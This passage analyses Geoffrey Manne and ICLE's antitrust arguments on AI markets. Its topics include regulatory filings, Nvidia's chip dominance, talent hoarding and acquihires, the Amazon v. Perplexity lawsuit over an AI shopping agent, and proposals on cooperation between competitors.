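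The British filing dealt with partnerships in the most detail. Amazon, one of ICLE's donors, had reportedly invested $4 billion in Anthropic, roughly 22% of the company's $18.4 billion value at the time, and got no board seat. Microsoft had invested $16 million in the French start-up Mistral, less than 1% of its value. It had also hired two of Inflection's three founders and paid $620 million for a non-exclusive right to sell access to Inflection's model. Manne and colleagues argued that none of this gave the investor control or shut anyone else out. They added that false positives are especially harmful in an industry like AI, because Britain had a chance to attract investment that stricter European rules might drive away, but they did not estimate the harm.

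The CMA's decisions on the two Microsoft deals mostly supported them. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, the CMA found that Microsoft could not influence Mistral's policy, and on 4 September 2024 it cleared the Inflection deal because Inflection did little business in Britain. But its reasoning was different. With Mistral, it also asked whether the start-up had come to depend on Microsoft through their other agreements, which a count of shares and board seats would miss. And it decided that merger law did cover the Inflection deal, since the core team had moved to Microsoft with its know-how and Microsoft had access to Inflection's intellectual property. Eleven weeks later, Manne and colleagues told the Japanese agency that hiring Inflection's founders "currently does not fall under the scope of merger laws", the same words they had used in May.

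Canada's Competition Bureau had suggested that mergers involving chip and cloud suppliers could need extra scrutiny because those markets were already concentrated. Manne and colleagues replied that the concern was theoretical. They cited an article by Jonathan Barnett to show that acquisitions by large firms encourage investment in start-ups, though the passage they quoted was about drug companies.

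The Canadian filing, which Manne signed, suggested that Canada could adopt a risk-based approach similar to that of the EU's AI Act, and said that the Act, "if implemented reasonably", might support innovation. This is hard to reconcile with the filing he had signed a year earlier, in 2023, which warned against any single regulatory scheme for AI. The EU's law is the kind of broad framework that filing opposed. The difference may be due to his Canadian co-author.

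Japan's agency put Nvidia's share of the market for GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run AI models, at about 80%. Manne and colleagues answered that AMD and Intel make competing chips, that Google has its own, and that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were developing theirs. They wrote that Nvidia's share "could be much lower than 80%" if one counted every processor that can do AI work. They also argued that a price rise would tempt other chipmakers to switch production, noting that Nvidia itself had come to AI from video games. Nvidia would not gain by refusing to sell, they added, because it would lose the revenue.

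This answer has much less support than the one on data. They admitted that Intel was behind, and the news story they cited was about Intel missing a $500 million sales goal for its AI chips. An ordinary processor can run some AI software, but it belongs in the same market only if enough buyers would switch to it when Nvidia raised its prices. Manne had insisted on that test in 2005, yet the filing contains no evidence that enough buyers would switch. The argument about lost revenue applies to an outright refusal to sell, but not to high prices or to a shortage in which Nvidia chooses who gets chips first.

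### Chips, cloud computing and capital

Many of ICLE's opponents based their arguments on more than data. In a 2023 statement that Manne and Auer quote, the FTC listed "cloud-based or local computing power" before training data among the inputs that large firms control. The CMA counted 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review into AI Foundation Models*. In Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators*, a group of campaigners told the European Commission that power in generative AI "is already highly concentrated" and blamed decades of weak enforcement.

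The success of start-ups counts against the theory about data, but it fits the theory about computing power well. OpenAI did not need Google's data, but it needed money and computers. Microsoft supplied both and had a reported 49% stake in it by early 2024. Anthropic took billions from Amazon. A critic can accept the February article in full and still say that nobody reaches the front of the field without a large company's backing. Manne and colleagues would reply that the deals show competition working, because start-ups choose them freely and the money lets them challenge the leader.

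Manne and Auer's audience figures date from 2023, so they show how the market began, not who leads it in late 2026. They still count against the claim about data, since a firm without a platform's records got ahead of the platforms. They are little help in testing the claim about computing power, which depends on whether a start-up can get enough chips and cloud capacity without giving a large company a stake. According to the Justice Department filing, AI start-ups were also raising significant sums from other sources, which suggests that capital, at least, was available elsewhere.

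Chips are the hardest case for Easterbrook's argument, which depends on high profits attracting competitors who then bring prices down. Nvidia did have competitors by November 2024. AMD had launched a new AI chip, and Google considered its own chip about as good as Nvidia's. But Manne and colleagues offered Japan no evidence that these rivals had lowered prices, and by the Japanese agency's figure Nvidia still held about 80% of the GPU market.

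## Manne and ICLE in 2026: AI talent, AI agents and cooperation between labs

Few people can design and train the most advanced AI models, and large companies have offered some of them pay packages of $100 million or more. In 2026 Manne wrote about the claim that these companies hire researchers partly to keep them away from rivals. He also wrote about Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. ICLE also asked the American government to say when competitors may work together, in a filing that does not carry Manne's name.

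### Do large companies hoard researchers?

Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown University argue in a working paper, "Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation", that dominant firms sometimes hoard AI talent. Manne replied in the summer or autumn of 2026 with *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, a post on Truth on the Market. By his account, Wu and Qian's model starts from the shortage of top AI researchers. In the model, a dominant firm protects its profits by keeping researchers "on the bench", where challengers can't hire them, and society loses whatever they would have discovered elsewhere.

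A firm might pay for a researcher whose work it doesn't need in order to keep her from a challenger. In a hypothetical example, the firm earns $100 million a year, and a challenger who hired her would earn $40 million and cut the firm's profit to $30 million. The challenger would pay her up to $40 million, but the firm would lose $70 million if she left, so it can outbid the challenger even if it has nothing for her to do. If a second researcher is just as good, the firm would have to spend $80 million to hire both and protect $70 million in profit, so hoarding researchers would no longer be worthwhile.

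The theory therefore depends on how scarce researchers are. Fernandez-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti also model incumbents hiring researchers defensively in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*. The strategy works in their model because higher pay does little to increase the supply of researchers, and they find that this is true of the United States.

Wu and Qian found that after a Supreme Court decision weakened software patents (most likely *Alice v. CLS Bank* in 2014), one group of the software companies they studied kept more of its skilled employees. Manne accepts that finding but objects that everything else, including the idle researchers, the excluded rivals and the lost discoveries, comes from the model's assumptions. He adds that nearly all of those assumptions rule out a more ordinary explanation, good management. He quotes the economist Ronald Coase's 1972 remark that an economist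 who doesn't understand a business practice looks for a monopoly explanation.

Manne is right about the data. A company that can no longer patent an invention has an obvious reason to keep the engineers who understand it, and it may be working them hard. To show hoarding, Wu and Qian would need evidence that the retained staff did little, or that rivals wanted them and did worse without them. But the finding doesn't establish good management either, because a company that was hoarding would also keep more staff.

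Akcigit and Goldschlag provide better evidence for the theory in *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone*, which follows the careers of more than 760,000 American inventors. Compared with inventors who joined young firms, those who joined large incumbents gained 12.6% in earnings, while their innovative output fell by 6 to 11%. Career stage and occupation did not explain the pattern. It fits a model in which the incumbent hires an inventor and then shelves her idea, but it also fits more ordinary explanations, such as bureaucracy. The study covers the whole economy, so it can't show what AI companies are doing.

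Manne came to the subject as a sceptic. In January 2025, Manne and Albrecht (2025) replied in *Labor Antitrust* to the law professor Eric Posner, who wanted antitrust agencies to scrutinise labour markets more closely. Albrecht, Auer and Manne (2025) made the academic case in *Labor Monopsony and Antitrust Enforcement*. In labour markets, monopsony is an employer's power to hold down pay. The hoarding theory needs a separate answer because the researchers are highly paid and the harm falls on rivals and their potential customers.

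Garden leave is harder to dismiss than the software data, because Manne's criticism of the patent evidence does not apply to it. Al-Sibai's *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around* relays a report that some British staff of Google DeepMind must spend six months, or occasionally a year, on paid leave after they resign. The leave keeps them from joining competitors for a while, though Google is not hiring them to sit idle, since they had already decided to go.

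One of Wu and Qian's proposals, a limit on garden leave, can therefore be justified without their model. They also want narrower non-compete agreements for publicly funded researchers, and institutional pressure on firms to keep frontier talent "actively deployed". The last proposal would be difficult to apply, because someone would have to decide whether a researcher who had spent a year on a failed project had been deployed or left idle.

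### When the team is the competitor

Some companies go further and hire most of a start-up's staff at once. A deal made mainly to get the staff is called an acquihire. In AI, the buyer often also licenses the start-up's technology and leaves the company behind as a shell. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that his agency will check whether these deals are a way to avoid merger review. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called them a "red flag".

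ICLE has published at least two defences of acquihires. Both are unsigned in ICLE's reprints, and neither appears in Manne's archive. *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* compares the worry about acquihires to an earlier one about "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant firm buys a young rival to shut it down. The evidence for killer acquisitions came from drug companies, and the post warns against assuming that digital markets work the same way. This caution is sensible, although Manne and his colleagues had relied on a passage about drug companies in their 2024 Canadian filing. The post accepts that acquihires can harm competition and recommends judging them under existing merger law.

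The other piece, reprinted in ICLE's *May 2026* digest, is more dismissive. It argues that the effect on a market is too brief to fall under the Clayton Act's ban on harmful mergers, because staff can leave again, and that the harm is too speculative for the Sherman Act. Acquihires also give founders a way out of a struggling company and protect their reputations.

Hannah Pittock disputes the premise in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Antitrust lawyers normally treat hiring as a purchase from a supplier and presume it is harmless. Most companies can survive losing an engineer because they also have factories, brands and distribution. Pittock argues that a leading AI start-up has little apart from its team, since it can rent computing power and buy data. A rival that hires the whole team has therefore absorbed a competitor, even if the deal isn't labelled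 an acquisition. If some of the staff later leave, the company, its plans and the experiments it would have run are still lost.

Her main example is Inflection. According to *Rethinking Asset Acquisitions* (Fridman, 2026), it had raised more than $1.5 billion and employed over 70 people, and a year after its founding investors valued it at over $4 billion. Microsoft made job offers to Inflection's staff, but the deal also included terms that ordinary job changes don't need. Pittock lists a licence, a promise by Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring, a change to a credit line and an agreement on transition services.

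Manne's reply to Wu and Qian does not answer Pittock's argument, which doesn't depend on anyone being idle. Microsoft could give every Inflection researcher useful work and there would still be one fewer independent developer. Manne's own earlier work supports her argument. He and Auer argued in 2024 that engineering skill matters more in AI than owning data. If so, a buyer that takes a start-up's engineers gets most of what made the start-up a threat.

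Pittock's argument is weakest on computing power. If start-ups can rent it as easily as she suggests, investors can back another team, and losing one matters less. If they can't, a competitor needs more than a team, because it also needs access to computing power. Which of these is true will vary from deal to deal. Britain treated the Inflection deal as a merger before clearing it, which suggests that ordinary merger law can handle this variation, provided the regulator doesn't exempt a deal just because it is described as hiring.

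### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a shopper asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Only the shopper's browser communicates with Amazon, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

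Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. The CFAA makes it an offence to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal.

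Manne's post on the case, *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, came out on the day of the appeal hearing, which Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) dates to 11 June 2026. The post is in his archive but uses "we", so he may have had a co-author, though ICLE's reprint names none. The post described the question of existing law as the easy one and said Amazon "will probably win, and probably should".

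Precedent gave him good reason to think so. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held that a website can shut out another company even when users have shared their passwords with it, and that the company breaks the CFAA if it carries on after a warning letter. Others were less sure that the case applied. Kieran McCarthy pointed out in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* (2026) that Power Ventures had built a competing service and collected Facebook users' information, while Comet's users were only shopping. A writer for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, thought in *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* that Amazon's complaint came down to a breach of its terms, which the Supreme Court had held was not enough under the CFAA.

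On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The shopper was the person using it to visit Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so Perplexity had not accessed them. The judges said the court in *Power Ventures* had focused on authorisation and simply assumed access. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

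So Manne's prediction was wrong, at least about the injunction, and the court also rejected the reading of the statute behind his "probably should". The case did less to weaken the post's main argument, which was that Amazon was really defending property and contract interests, under principles judges had worked out long before Congress passed the CFAA. Manne expected any new statute on AI agents to depart from those principles and make matters worse. He and his colleagues had argued similarly in a 2023 filing that existing law could deal with most misuse of AI. The post's argument also gave Amazon, an ICLE donor, the result it wanted but not the legal theory.

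The judges refused to extend a hacking law to a dispute about shopping, and they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But they did not endorse Manne's alternative. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and said that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also avoided a bad result just by reading an old statute carefully, which suggests that the "statute trap" in Manne's title is easier to escape than he feared.

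Contract law also poses a problem for Amazon, because its terms bind its customers. If the customer is the one visiting the site, the customer is also the one breaking the terms, and Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own shoppers. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, warns that if websites rely more on such terms, people could accidentally break the law during ordinary browsing. He also asks why the law should not back a preference that Amazon has stated so clearly.

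Two older cases suggest that other claims against Perplexity could succeed. hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, won its CFAA argument in the Ninth Circuit but later lost on contract, and accepted $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. But hiQ had itself broken LinkedIn's user agreement, by scraping and using fake profiles. Goldman's example, Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG on several legal theories, is closer to Perplexity's position. As he reads the case, RMG supplied ticket-buying software that brokers then ran themselves.

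Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity had told the court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The ruling depended on how Comet works, so proof that Perplexity had misdescribed Comet could reopen the question of access. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store, which shows that it can sometimes keep an agent out without going to court.

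Manne does not seem to have responded to the ruling. The three posts after *WarGames* in his archive are about AI talent, a New York bill on delivery drivers, and Richard Posner.

### Cooperation between competitors

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked what guidance businesses needed on working with competitors. The agencies had withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 in December 2024 without replacing them. ICLE filed comments in or after April 2026 without naming an author, although Manne and colleagues had put their names to its July 2024 filing on AI competition. The 2026 comments are therefore evidence of ICLE's position, but only indirect evidence of the views of Manne, its president.

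ICLE mainly asks for safe harbours, market-share limits below which the agencies will normally not challenge a collaboration. It wants them to restore the old general limit, a combined 20% share of any affected market, and to set the limit for joint research at 25%, the European Union's figure. ICLE reasons that partners with a small share can't raise prices because their customers will go elsewhere. It argues that joint research deserves a higher limit because other firms learn from research without paying for it, so companies do too little. Partners who outgrew the limit would keep their protection for two years, since otherwise a successful project would create a legal risk.

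Under two further proposals, companies could share some information whatever their market share. They could pool data, including AI training data, if an independent body ran the pool, the data were aggregated or anonymised, the pool excluded current prices and business plans, and others could join on equal terms. They could also exchange technical information about cyberattacks. ICLE wants the agencies to act on pricing software only where they can identify how competitors are coordinating, for example by feeding confidential data into a shared program.

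In its 2026 comments, ICLE said that training often needs extremely large datasets and that start-ups may have to pool data to match established companies. This seems at odds with Manne and Auer's view in 2024 that extra data adds little once a firm has enough.

In its comments, ICLE mentions AI safety only as an example of the harm legal uncertainty causes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models they had already released. ICLE cites a *Lawfare* article suggesting that antitrust concerns may have led them to exclude unreleased models. It also cites Anthropic's statement that clearer rules would help AI companies decide whether and how to work together on safety standards. But Anthropic wrote that in June 2023, when the old guidelines were still in force, so restoring them would not provide the clarity it asked for.

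The new safe harbours would not help the leading developers much either, because a safety agreement among most of them would almost certainly cover more than 25% of the market. ICLE asks for favourable treatment of "safety" standards, by which it means standards for workplace safety and professional training.

The comments do not mention an agreement to pause AI development. ICLE would keep the old exceptions to the safe harbours, including one for agreements that courts condemn without a detailed inquiry. An agreement between rivals to stop building a product could well fall under that exception, because agreements to limit output are a classic form of cartel. By 2026 the AI industry had called for an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate their self-regulation, according to ProMarket's *Big Tech* page. An exemption would take the conduct outside antitrust law, whereas a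 safe harbour only indicates what the two agencies are likely to do, and a private plaintiff could still sue.

Manne does not appear to have published a view on catastrophic risks from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. None of the posts listed in his archive since January 2025 is about either subject, but this does not indicate what he thinks about them.
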